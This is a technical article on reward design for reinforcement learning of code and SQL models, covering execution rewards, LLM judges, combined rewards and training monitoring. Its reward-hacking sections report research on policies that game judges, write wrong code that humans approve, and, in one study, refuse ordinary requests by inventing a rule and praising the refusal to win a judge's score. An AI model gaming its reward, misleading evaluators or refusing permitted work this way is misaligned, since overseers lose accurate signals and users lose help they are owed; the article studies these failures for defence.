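The trained reward model had a higher AUC than the fixed rules but produced worse policies in all four comparisons, so AUC didn't fully predict the training results here. This is another reason to test a reward on the policy's own groups instead of relying on a general set of pairs.

The execution reward in this study had four levels: 1 for the right result, −0.3 for a wrong one, −0.6 for an error while running and −1 for a syntax error. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a fine-grained score does against pass or fail. It fits better with the idea that the network makes fewer grading errors than execution on a single database, at least on queries like those in Spider.

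An earlier version of the network did worse than execution, so Weng and colleagues looked at cases where the two disagreed and added 3,397 training pairs that targeted the mistakes. Many of these pairs changed a single detail, such as replacing AND with OR or removing a column.

Speed may be the more dependable benefit. The network took 0.023 seconds per query, compared with 1.088 seconds for execution and 0.095 for the trained reward model. The network still needs a reference query for every question, so it can't provide more training questions.

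RuCo-C, also from ByteDance, is designed to remove that requirement. In *Beyond Query-Level Comparison* (2025), Wang, Song and colleagues describe a judge that writes criteria for each query and then a critique based on them. Reinforcement learning then uses this more detailed feedback, with rewards that change during training. The paper reports that RuCo-C beats existing methods at evaluating SQL, which is evidence about the judge's accuracy. It would be hard to attribute a better policy to any one part of the method, because it changes the source, detail and schedule of the reward together.

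### Comparisons that separate the explanations

To find out why a score helps, a trainer can convert it to pass or fail by choosing a cut-off. CodeScaler's average scores were 10.94 for correct programs and 3.77 for wrong ones, so a cut-off of about 7 might work, though the trainer should choose it on labelled programs before training. This makes three comparisons possible, each changing one thing:

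| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Full scores against the same scores converted to pass or fail | Finer scores |
| Scores converted to pass or fail against test results, on the same problems | Fewer harmful errors |
| The same scorer with and without extra problems that have no tests | More training problems |

CodeScaler's run on 44,000 problems comes close to the last of these, and suggests a gain of about one point. The experiment with two reward models on rStarCoder suggests that errors matter, but the two models were trained on different problems and programs as well as different tests. Evidence for finer scores is also indirect. Adding SWE-RM's score to the tests gained three points on SWE-bench Verified, but the score may have corrected some of the tests' mistakes as well as separating answers that the tests graded the same. The partial credit for SQL results that Papicchio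 and colleagues studied is cleaner evidence, because it came from execution and needed no reward model. Its benefit depended on the policy.

None of this evidence directly tests the five-class scale. CodeScaler learned to rank programs from tens of thousands of examples written by a policy and labelled by tests, and its scores rarely tie. The prompted judge in the Novo Nordisk papers had no such training, and neither paper compared it with code execution as a source of reward.

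An experiment could compare the two kinds of reward in steps by training one policy on a reward model's continuous scores, a second on the same scores rounded to five levels, and a third on five labels from a prompted judge. Any drop in performance from the first policy to the second would come from using only five levels, and any further drop with the third would come from the judge.

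## How training comes to reward plausible but wrong code

A judge that makes few errors before training can make many more during it. If the judge overrates one kind of wrong program, the policy learns to write that kind more often, which gives the judge more chances to repeat the mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises in this way but the code doesn't improve. The harm depends more on which programs the judge misgrades than on how many.

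### How a type of program spreads

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare GRPO to natural selection. In the simplest version of this idea, a policy writes a few types of program, and the share of each type changes at the rate

share × (the type's reward − the average reward)

Any type with an above-average reward spreads, even if its programs are wrong.

Suppose that 20 percent of a policy's programs are correct, 50 percent are wrong but believable, and 30 percent are obvious failures. One judge accepts every correct program, nine in ten of the believable ones and none of the failures. Another judge accepts just as many wrong programs but spreads its errors evenly over both kinds:

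| Type of program | Share | Average reward, errors on believable code only | Average reward, errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but believable | 50% | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Obvious failure | 30% | 0 | 0.56 |
| All programs | 100% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Both judges accept 45 of every 80 wrong programs and give the same average reward. But plausible wrong code earns more than 0.65 from the first judge and less than that from the second, so it becomes more common when training uses the first judge and less common when it uses the second.

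With the first judge, believable wrong code grows from 50 to about 63 percent of all programs. By then so many programs are correct that the average reward reaches 0.9, and the share of believable wrong code starts to fall. At that peak, the judge accepts 85 percent of wrong programs, up from 56 percent at the start. The rate rises, even though the judge hasn't changed, because the wrong programs it used to reject have almost disappeared.

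Correct code eventually prevails here only because its average reward is 0.1 higher, and training may stop long before then. If the judge also rejected 10 percent of correct programs, both types would average a reward of 0.9 and grow at the same pace until 71 percent of programs were plausible but wrong. If it rejected 15 percent of correct programs, perhaps because they looked unfamiliar, plausible but wrong code would eventually replace all other code.

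Real training may favor believable wrong code more than this model does. In the theory of Shang and colleagues, training also reinforces common answers faster than rare ones, so the share of believable wrong code would at first grow by a larger percentage than the share of correct code.

### Random and systematic errors

The chance of a random error may depend on whether a program is correct, but not on what it looks like. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 20 percent of programs, correct code gets an average reward of 0.8 and wrong code gets 0.2. Correct code still gets more, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The gap is 0.2 at an error rate of 40 percent and zero at 50 percent, and above that training favours wrong code.

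The gap is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts. Rad and colleagues show that when grading errors are random, the sign of the gap determines whether the policy learns, and its size affects only how fast. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on Python problems with artificial grading errors, and its accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

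This rule fails when the judge accepts some wrong programs much more often than others. The first judge in the table accepts all correct programs and 56 percent of wrong ones, a difference of 0.44, yet plausible wrong code still becomes more common early in training.

Some random errors do less damage than others. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on MBPP's short Python problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups. The scores below come from running the real tests on 90 other problems near the end of training:

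| Groups with inverted results | Average test score | Change from no errors, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | |
| 10% | 88.4% | −0.6 points (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 points (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 points (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 points (−13.1 to −3.8) |

Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the passing program normally has an advantage of 1.73, but inversion changes it to −1.73. If this happens a fifth of the time, the program's average advantage is still about 1.04, so training still favors it on average.

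Errors that affect individual programs instead change the ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of 10 percent of individual programs, the best score during training was 86.4 percent, compared with 88.0 percent when they inverted 30 percent of whole groups. The lower figure comes from only two runs. In both experiments, the errors were also redrawn each time a problem came up, so no type of wrong program was reliably graded as correct.

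Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid. Their task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, not coding, because this let them start with a perfect checker and add one kind of error at a time:

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random acceptance or rejection | Slower, but a similar final result |
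| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, but a similar final result |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Progress stops early |
| Accepts close answers only if they are too high, or only if they are too low | Worse than accepting both |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain word | Progress stops early or accuracy collapses, depending on the word |

A policy can learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and one policy learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the checker counted close answers as correct, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all groups then had uniform rewards, so the policy had little to learn from.

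The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. Accepting only answers that were too high produced fewer errors at the start than also accepting answers that were too low, but it pushed the policy in one direction. In the tests with words, one common word led the policy only to add a polite opening to otherwise normal working. Another led it to write program code and invent the output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Egashira and colleagues found that common habits did the most damage when answers that contained them were usually worse than average.

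### A judge in place of the tests

Plesner and colleagues also replaced their test runs with a judge. The judge read each program and its tests and predicted which tests would pass, and its predictions became the reward. These are the scores from running the tests on the 90 validation problems:

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.7% | |
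| Executed tests | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3 judge, 30B | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3 judge, 4B | 70.4% | 65.2% |

The larger judge came close to the real tests. With the smaller judge, the policy's test scores peaked early and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising, as one would expect from reward hacking. But the rewards came from training problems and the test scores from validation problems, so the comparison doesn't prove reward hacking.

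Both judges recognized over 90 percent of the passing results, but the smaller one accepted more results that should have failed. The smaller judge may be more prone to this error, but each judge graded a different policy's programs, and a judge's verdicts look less reliable when its policy writes fewer correct programs. Having both judges grade the same programs would show whether the difference comes from the judges or the programs.

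Each judge had only one run, and the paper's appendices list several gaps in the records. Plesner and colleagues can't identify the exact version of the software each run used, or whether the judges assessed tests one at a time or in batches. Two surviving versions of the code reward missing or poor programs differently, and nobody knows which version applied to which judge. The individual records for another measure, the share of problems solved in several attempts, are lost.

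Some of the improvement may also come from the policy learning to finish its answers rather than to write better code. Before training, it often ran out of space without producing a program. In the experiments with artificial errors, the penalty for a missing program stayed accurate even when the test results were wrong, so the policy could still learn to finish.

These runs show that a judge can replace execution on short problems with little loss, but not how accurate the judge has to be. The judge was also given the actual tests, so its task was more precise than deciding how good a SQL query is.

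### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stronger judge would solve this problem. The study used general instructions, such as writing an essay, rather than code, so the answers couldn't be checked by running them. A large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, used them to train policies, and had the reference judge score the policies' answers.

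Some of the small judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and others gave a score immediately. The agreement column shows how well each judge matched the reference judge before policy training, with 100 as a perfect match:

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
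| 8B, learned to reason without the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, learned from the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, learned from the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it, and larger judges only delayed this. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less often than the 14B judges did, but appeared to produce much better policies.

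When Liu and colleagues read the answers, however, they found that these policies had learned to deceive the reference judge as well. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. The trick still worked after they revised the reference judge's instructions several times to counter it.

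The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. On creative writing it scored 89.6 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. The policies' scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a shorter experiment would not have shown most of the effect.

Running the code against tests would immediately expose a refusal or an invented rule. The warning applies to evaluations that use judges throughout, such as the *Sparks* preprint, in which o3-mini both rewarded the policies and graded their final answers. Using a second judge is a better check than reusing the first, but the second can have the same weakness.

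A strong judge can still greatly reduce the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria on which three models from different companies all disagreed with the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't grow.

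The most common mistake they found was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement, such as one of two conditions. A judge grading SQL makes the same mistake when it overlooks the missing DISTINCT in query C.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds

A policy can exploit a weakness only if it happens to write something that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

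exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × chance that the judge accepts them

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 0.1 percent of answers and that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time receives about 0.2 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 5 percent of answers and that the judge accepts only 30 percent of the time receives about 3.8. Training should find the more common pattern first, although the judge is far less likely to accept it.

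Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and seven judges. They used 14 patterns that contain no solution, such as stray punctuation or a bare claim to be correct. The policy almost never wrote these by itself, so they first trained it on examples containing them at different rates. They then measured exposure and ran GRPO with the judge as the only source of reward.

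The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern that the policy wrote most often came first in only 2. The researchers recorded predictions for six further runs before training, and all six were right.

Policies exploited the judges only on hard problems. When most answers in a group fail, a wrong answer that fools the judge gets a large advantage, about 2.6 times what it would get on an easy problem. Overall accuracy was again a misleading guide to which judges policies would exploit. One judge graded 97.9 percent of ordinary answers correctly, yet policies exploited it in all three hard-problem runs, while a judge that graded 93.3 percent correctly was exploited in only one of three.

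Without the added examples, the policy found no weakness within 300 steps. That is reassuring about bizarre answers, at least for a small policy and a short run, but less so about ordinary mistakes, which a policy already makes often. If 10 percent of its queries lack a necessary DISTINCT and the judge accepts one in ten of them, the policy gets 2.6 rewards per step from that mistake. It gets almost none from a meaningless answer that it writes once in 10,000 times, even if the judge always accepts it.

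Exposure is only a count of rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that a pattern will spread. As in the growth model, the judge must also accept the pattern more often than it accepts the average answer in the group. This condition is easiest to meet on hard questions, where the average acceptance rate is low.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines how training amplifies such preferences. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general instructions and health questions, again not code. One judge scored each answer, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed layout or self-praise. Because the researchers knew the exact bonus, they could separate it from the rest of the score.

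The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. It tended to do so sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. For general instructions, exploitation began around step 116 for certain words, which were slightly more common in good answers, and around step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in bad ones. This is a concern for code because correct programs often have clear names, comments and familiar structure. Training can at first reinforce these features along with correctness, and a judge that overvalues them may then reward wrong programs that have them.

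The bonuses also made the policy worse at following instructions. On a separate test, it scored 31.7 percent before any training and 33.3 percent after training without a bonus, but only 27.3 percent after training with the bonus for certain words and 23.7 percent with the bonus for self-praise.

### Wrong programs that people accept

Human judges may have the same weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training a model for human approval made its wrong programs harder for people to catch. Ten students with programming experience had up to ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs the model wrote after training, although the share of correct ones barely changed. Their false positive rate, the share of incorrect programs they approved, rose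 by 18.3 points.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They used this as a substitute for human approval because a pilot study showed that people usually tried a couple of simple tests. The policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed others. These programs had fewer of the common errors that people check for, and they became harder to read.

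Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original code and raised doubts about the experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for ICLR Blogposts. They found that the software cut off roughly a third of the programming problems before the policy saw them. It also limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged short, dense programs that were hard to check.

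Chandna and colleagues found more serious faults in a separate experiment on questions about stories, where the policy usually received too little of the story to determine the answer. With full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or the human study, so the programming result has been neither replicated nor refuted. Its size may be partly due to the truncated problems.

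### Judges related to the policy

A judge from the same model family as the policy may share its misunderstandings. If a policy leaves out DISTINCT because it doesn't expect a JOIN to produce duplicate rows, the judge may make the same assumption and accept the query. The policy would then write the mistake often and the judge would often miss it, so both parts of exposure would be high. Zhang found that strong judges were much worse at spotting their own false positives than a small policy's, which supports this concern.

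The training experiments don't isolate the effect of using a judge from the same model family as the policy. Plesner and colleagues used Qwen3 models for the policy and both judges, with no judge from another family for comparison. The 30B judge worked well, so a judge from the policy's family can still be effective. The 4B judge's poor result could come from its size, its relation to the policy, or both.

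A judge from a different developer isn't necessarily independent of the policy either. In *Sparks*, an OpenAI model judged Qwen and LLaMA policies that had first learned from worked solutions written by that same model. The policies could have picked up its habits before it graded them. The deceptive answers in the study by Liu and colleagues also worked on judges from two families, Qwen3 and OpenAI's.

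For evaluation, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a growing gap as a sign of exploitation. This can reveal weaknesses that only the training judge has, but the gap stays small if the policy exploits a weakness both judges share. For code, running tests can reveal a shared weakness because the results don't depend on either judge.

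### Showing the judge a reference query

The SQL judge arguably has an easier task than most of these judges because it is given a correct query and only has to find the differences. A confident comment or an invented rule should therefore have little influence on its grade. The policy is never shown the correct query, so it can't copy it.

Giving the judge a reference makes exploitation harder, but still possible. The judges that Lyu and colleagues tested also had the correct answer for comparison, and several still accepted answers that contained no solution. One newer judge, with 35 billion parameters, accepted a single punctuation mark as the answer to 85 percent of the problems. Checking that an answer contains a valid query would remove such cases, but it wouldn't catch Query C, which is valid and differs from the reference by only one word.

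Suppose half of a policy's answers to a hard question are like C, some are correct, and the rest contain no query. If only Excellent queries earn a reward, C spreads when the judge overlooks the missing DISTINCT often enough to lift C above the average. With five grades from 0 to 1, C earns 0.5 even if the judge never overlooks it:

| Correct answers | Only Excellent earns a reward | Five grades, no errors by the judge |
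|---|---|---|
| 20% | C spreads if the judge misses the error over 40% of the time | C earns 0.5, the average is 0.45, and C spreads |
| 2% | C spreads if the judge misses the error over 4% of the time | C earns 0.5, the average is 0.27, and C spreads |

When only Excellent counts, the reference helps because a judge that carefully compares the two queries should rarely miss the difference. This matters most on hard questions, where one miss in 20 is enough for C to spread. With five grades, comparing more carefully can't stop C from spreading, because Above average is the correct grade for it. C keeps spreading until correct answers outnumber those that contain no query.

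The reference can also make C more common. If the judge marks down correct queries like A for looking different from the reference, the average grade falls, and C can beat it with a lower grade.

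## Combining grades with execution and checking the run

Running the queries separates A, which is correct but looks unfamiliar, from C. However, it gives B, C, D and E the same reward of 0. Trainers have combined execution with graded rewards in several ways, and the choice affects whether a wrong query can still get a higher reward than a correct one.

### Adding the rewards together

The simplest method is a weighted sum. Suppose a trainer adds execution to the judge's grade and the string-matching score:

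R = w × e + g + s

Here e is 1 if the query returns the right result and 0 otherwise, g is the grade from 0 to 1, s is the string-matching score, and w is the weight on execution. If w = 1 and the judge grades A as Very bad and C, correctly, as Above average, A's total is 1 + 0 + 0.19 = 1.19 and C's is 0 + 0.5 + 0.86 = 1.36. C earns more, although only A returns the right result.

An execution weight above 1.17 would put A first in this example. To rank every correct query above every wrong one, the execution weight has to exceed the combined weight of all the terms on which a wrong query could score higher, which here means w > 2.

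*Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) gives execution a weight of 3, the judge a weight of 2, and a weight of 1 each to valid syntax, the right tables and columns, overlapping word pairs and the required answer format. If the judge scored every query, a wrong query could score higher than a correct one, because the judge, tables and columns, and word pairs are together worth up to 4 points, while execution is worth only 3.

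Their reward avoids this by calling the judge only when a query fails execution. Correct queries automatically get the full judge score. Leaving aside the format point, a correct query earns at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and a wrong one at most 5. This rule matters for A, which uses a nested SELECT, because the judge is instructed to prefer an INNER JOIN.

The table shows the results of applying these weights to the five queries, with the five grades as the judge's scores and the point for format left out. The result for B assumes that software can still read the table and column names in it.

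| Query | Execution | Judge | Syntax | Tables and columns | Word pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 7.09 |
| B, missing bracket | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 3.32 |
| C, missing DISTINCT | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 3.77 |
| D, several mistakes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 2.85 |
| E, no query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scores far higher than the others, but C is slightly above the average of 3.41, so training on this group would make C more likely too. The point for syntax also moves C above B, though the judge ranked B higher.

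Pourreza and colleagues added the rewards one at a time while training a Qwen2.5-Coder policy with 7 billion parameters. These are the execution accuracies on BIRD's development questions:

| Rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 58.73% |
| Execution | 62.32% |
| Execution and syntax | 62.84% |
| Execution, syntax, tables and columns | 63.10% |
| All except the judge | 63.75% |
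| All | 64.01% |
| Judge only | 63.75% |

The judge's final contribution was 0.26 points, or four questions. It was 0.72 points when the researchers gave the policy exactly the tables and columns it needed. Either gain could be due to chance.

The judge alone did better than execution alone by 1.43 points. If this run also gave correct queries full marks automatically, execution still determined which queries got the top reward, so the result would not show that a judge can replace execution.

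### Paying for quality only when the code works

A gate is stricter than a weighted sum. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used one to reward good reasoning. (An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO.) The policy writes out its reasoning before the program, and a trained reward model scores that reasoning. The total reward is

R = f + e + e × q

where f is 1 if the answer has the right format, e is 1 if the program passes every test, and q is the reasoning score from 0 to 1. Multiplying q by e means that a failed program earns nothing for its reasoning, however good it looks.

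If q were a judge's grade for SQL, A would earn between 1 and 2 plus the format point, and B, C and D would earn only the format point. So a gate can't provide a signal when every query fails. It helps when every query passes, because a binary reward would give them all the same score.

Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on programming problems. Its average score over several benchmarks was 50.4 before training, 54.9 after training on tests and format, and 58.5 with the gated reasoning score. The reward model that produced the reasoning score chose the better reasoning in only 62.6 percent of 219 pairs.

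They also tried two looser versions for 500 steps. One added q to the other rewards, and the other multiplied q by the share of tests passed. Both did worse than the gate, and addition did worst. With addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the policy's performance on code stagnated. With the gate, the score rose slowly and the policy's code kept improving.

A gate keeps the reward for every correct program above the reward for every wrong one, but training can still discourage a correct program. Suppose a group has three correct queries with quality scores of 1, 1 and 0, and one wrong query. Their rewards, without the format point, are 2, 2, 1 and 0. The third correct query's reward is below the average of 1.25, so its advantage is negative, at −0.30. This could happen to A if the quality judge gives unfamiliar queries low scores.

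A smaller weight on quality prevents this. If the extra reward is b × q instead of q, the worst case in a group of N is one correct query with no bonus, one wrong query, and N − 2 correct queries with the full bonus. The first query stays at or above the average if

b ≤ 1/(N − 2)

That is 0.5 for groups of four and about 0.17 for groups of eight. When every query in the group is correct, some will have negative advantages whatever the weight, because only their quality scores differ.

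### Ranking failures below every success

To get a signal from failures as well, a trainer can give them small rewards and leave a gap below the lowest reward for a correct program. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, did this while training a policy to write fast programs. Execution provides all of the reward, without a judge. The last column shows where the SQL queries would fall:

| Outcome | Reward | Query |
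|---|---|---|
| No program | −0.05 | E |
| Program doesn't compile | 0 | B |
| Program crashes | 0.05 | |
| Program runs but gives the wrong output | 0.10 | C and D |
| Program is correct | 0.15 to 1.26, depending on speed | A |

The order among failures reflects how far each program got. It ranks B below C and D, but the five grades rank B above both.

On 306 test problems, Jing and colleagues measured how many programs were correct and how many were also faster than a simple baseline program:

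| Reward for the Qwen3 32B policy | Correct | Correct and faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% |
| RLPF without the steps for failures | 39.5% | 31.1% |
| RLPF without the bonus for matching an expert's speed | 39.9% | 31.1% |
| Full RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% |

The full reward did best, but the experiments don't show that the steps for failures caused the improvement. Removing them lowered correctness by about 15 points, but so did removing a bonus of only 0.10 for matching an expert's speed, and it is hard to see why that bonus would affect correctness so much. Each reward had only one training run, so luck may explain part of these differences. Jing and colleagues caution that the results can't establish that any component is necessary.

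The same structure could hold the judge's five grades. A correct query would earn 1, whatever the judge thinks of it, and a failed query would earn c × g, where g is its grade from 0 to 1. Setting c to 1/(N − 1) or less keeps any failed query from gaining in a group that contains a correct one. With groups of eight and c = 0.14, the rewards would be:

| Query | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
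| Reward | 1 | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0 |

This keeps the judge's ranking when every query fails and stops C from benefiting once the policy finds A. A common mediocre query can still spread on questions where correct ones are rare. None of the studies here tested this combination with a prompted judge.

### Letting the judge run code

These designs use execution to limit the effect of the judge's mistakes, but the judge can also use it to avoid making them. For example, a judge that is unsure about C could create a small database with one French customer who placed two orders in 2024, then run C and the reference query on it. C would return 2 and the reference query would return 1.

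In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called TIR-Judge to write and run Python before giving a verdict. During training, a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 if it is in the right format and the judge's code runs without errors and no more than three times. A correct verdict that fails any of these conditions gets 0.1, and a wrong verdict gets 0.

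The table shows how often judges based on Qwen3 chose the better of two answers on CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark for judges of code. The judges didn't see a reference solution.

| Judge | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without running code | 34.5% | 60.8% |
| Untrained, able to run code | 29.2% | 54.9% |
| Trained to run code | 70.8% | 69.3% |

Giving an untrained judge the ability to run code made it less accurate. Training the judge helped greatly, though some of that gain may come from practice at judging in general. Xu and colleagues also trained judges on the same data without letting them run code. These judges did slightly better on chat and safety than the ones that could run code, but worse on reasoning tasks and on instructions that a program can check.

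TIR-Judge was also good at picking the best of several answers, but Xu and colleagues left training a policy on its verdicts for later work. A judge that can run code can still be inaccurate. Shen, Zhang and Wang tested Claude 5.5 judges that could run code, and even the best accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches.

### Turning a suspicion into a test

A judge can have a possible fault tested instead of deciding how much to deduct for it. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second model called the critic names one likely fault in each answer, and an outside validator checks it. For a program, the critic proposes a test case that it predicts the program will fail. The critic's reward is 1 if the program fails and 0 if it passes, and the program's reward is the reverse. Training updates both the critic and the policy, so the critic has to keep finding new faults as the policy improves.

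For query C, the critic might propose adding a French customer with two orders in 2024. This would expose the missing DISTINCT even if nobody in the original database had ordered twice. Query A would pass the same test despite its unusual wording. However, the validator would need to reject impossible databases. If the critic listed the same customer twice in the customer table, query A would count that customer twice and fail, although the real database may not allow duplicates.

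Wu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters and compared them with policies trained on ordinary test results or on AceCodeRM's score. These are averages over nine benchmark scores:

| Reward | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| AceCodeRM | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Test results | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| Critic and validator | 53.2 | 56.6 |

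The critic's version leads ordinary tests by less than one point. More notably, it used 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Its reward is more accurate but still pass or fail, with no partial credit.

Wu and colleagues also tried a critic that they didn't update. At first, 42.3 percent of its proposed tests exposed a real error, but this fell to 33.9 percent over three rounds as the policy learned to avoid the faults the critic looked for. The updated critic stayed above 39 percent. The final HumanEval scores differed by only two of 164 problems (93.3 against 92.1 percent).

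The method depends on the validator. In a separate experiment with biographies, Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and the share of correct facts fell from 81.7 percent to 60.7 percent, below the untrained model's 61.9 percent.

### Grading programs that already work

Two programs can pass the same tests even if one is slow, insecure or hard to read. A binary reward treats them alike, so telling them apart is the clearest use for an additional score. In Jing and colleagues' experiment, 36.6 percent of the correct programs from the policy trained only on correctness were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0 percent with RLPF.

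Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, rewarded readability, security and other qualities. Their score comes from static analysers, programs that look for known problems in code without running it. Each problem adds to a total W, from 0.5 for a minor note to 10 for a critical fault, and the quality score is

q = 1 / (1 + W)

The full reward is 0.2 for format, 0.3 times the share of tests passed, and 0.5 times q.

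They trained three small policies with and without the quality score. For the Qwen policy, people compared pairs of programs without knowing which version had written each one. In 78.6 percent of 159 comparisons (95 percent interval 71.6 to 84.3 percent), they preferred the program from the version trained with the quality score. This is good evidence that the analysers measured something people care about.

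The effect on correctness varied:

| Policy | Tests passed, without quality reward | Tests passed, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 30.5% | 21.7% |

The weights may explain the loss for OLMo, the weakest policy. A program that fails every test earns 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7 if the analysers find no problems in it. A program that passes every test earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64 if they find one problem of medium severity, for which W is 2.5. A policy that rarely writes working programs can therefore earn more by writing tidy ones that don't work. Giving the quality reward only when every test passes would reduce the first program's reward to 0.2 and leave the second's at 0.64.

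The extreme case is code that does almost nothing, which leaves an analyser almost nothing to criticize. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving generated code and found that policies trained on a single automatic quality score sometimes produce trivial code. Only 70 of the studies measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. For nearly three in ten of the reported quality gains, the studies did not report the effect on correctness.

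Kadam also warns against measuring an improvement with the same tool that produced it. In his tests, a simple baseline wrote several programs and kept the one that a ranking formula scored highest. Methods that used an analyser's feedback, or trained on it, clearly beat this baseline only on the analyser's count of problems. A separate judge rated the code from the feedback method lower for every model. The human comparisons in Robeyns and Aitchison's study avoid this problem, though they cover only the Qwen policy, whose correctness had also improved.

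### Monitoring a training run

During training, too, a trainer can't use the judge's rising grades to show that the policy is improving. The most useful check is to have the policy answer questions kept out of training at regular intervals, and plot the judge's average grade against execution accuracy. Both numbers should come from the same queries. Otherwise, they can diverge simply because one set of questions is harder.

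If the reward has several parts, the trainer should plot each one separately. Pourreza and colleagues found that their policies learned the answer format first, so an early rise in the total reward may reflect little improvement in SQL. In Fan and colleagues' experiment with simple addition, the separate reasoning curve showed the problem within 50 steps.

The more held-out questions there are, the smaller the drop in accuracy the trainer can detect. Pourreza and colleagues checked accuracy every 10 steps on a tenth of BIRD's development questions, or about 150. At an accuracy near 60 percent, the standard error is about 4 points, so a 3-point loss could not be distinguished from sampling error. With 500 questions, the standard error would be about 2 points.

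A more direct check for exploitation is the share of queries graded Excellent that fail execution. This share won't be zero even at the start, since some reference queries are wrong and the judge makes mistakes, but a steady rise is a warning sign. A second judge can help show whether the policy has learned the first judge's particular weaknesses.

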